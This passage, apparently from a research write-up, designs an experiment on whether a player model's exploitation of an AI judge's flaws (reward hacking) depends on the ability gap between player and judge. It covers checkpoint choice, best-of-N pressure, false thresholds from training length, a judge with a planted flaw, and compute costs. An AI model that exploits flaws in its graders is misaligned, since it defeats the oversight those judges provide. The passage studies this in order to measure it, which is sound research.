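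A decisive experiment would need many more players than the two or three sizes in most of these studies. Ten checkpoints from one model's initial training would provide players of increasing ability from the same model family. Each would face the same six or so judges, some clearly weaker than most of the players and some clearly stronger. The same gap in ability between player and judge would then occur with several different judges. If exploitation depends on this gap, the results for all judges should fall on one curve when plotted against it. If it depends on the judge's quality, each judge should have its own level of exploitation, whichever player it faces.

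Researchers would have to measure the judge's ability separately from its performance on a particular player's answers, for example by its accuracy at solving the problems and at grading a fixed set of solutions. They would also need to choose problems so that every player has about the same error rate. Otherwise, better players would make fewer mistakes and so seem to exploit the judge less.

Optimization pressure also has to be equal across players. Best-of-N is the simplest choice, because every player can draw the same number of outputs and none is trained further. For reinforcement learning, researchers could compare players at equal KL divergence, although this doesn't guarantee equal pressure.

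Training length can create a false capability threshold. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation of a flaw began after the player had collected between 234 and 804 rewards from it. The step at which it began was roughly inversely proportional to the initial rate of these rewards. In the main runs, exploitation did not begin within 300 steps for any flaw that initially yielded fewer than 1.92 rewards per step. If exploitation begins after 500 rewards and the rate stays constant, a player that collects 2.5 per step starts exploiting the flaw at step 200, and one that collects 1 per step starts at step 500. In a 300-step experiment, the first player would appear dangerous and the second safe, though their reward rates differ only by a factor of 2.5. Longer runs would reveal the false threshold, because it would shift to weaker players as training continued, while a real threshold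 would not.

The experiment should also include a judge with a planted flaw that a player can exploit only by getting many steps right. In theory this should produce a sharp threshold, so it would show whether the experiment can detect one. If exploitation jumped for the planted flaw but rose gradually for the judges' natural flaws, that would be stronger evidence that the natural flaws have no sharp threshold in the range tested.

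This experiment would be feasible on small models. Wang's 42 runs and related checks took about 67 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. Pairing ten players with six judges and repeating each pairing four times would take 240 runs, or roughly 400 hours at the same rate, and longer training would add to that.
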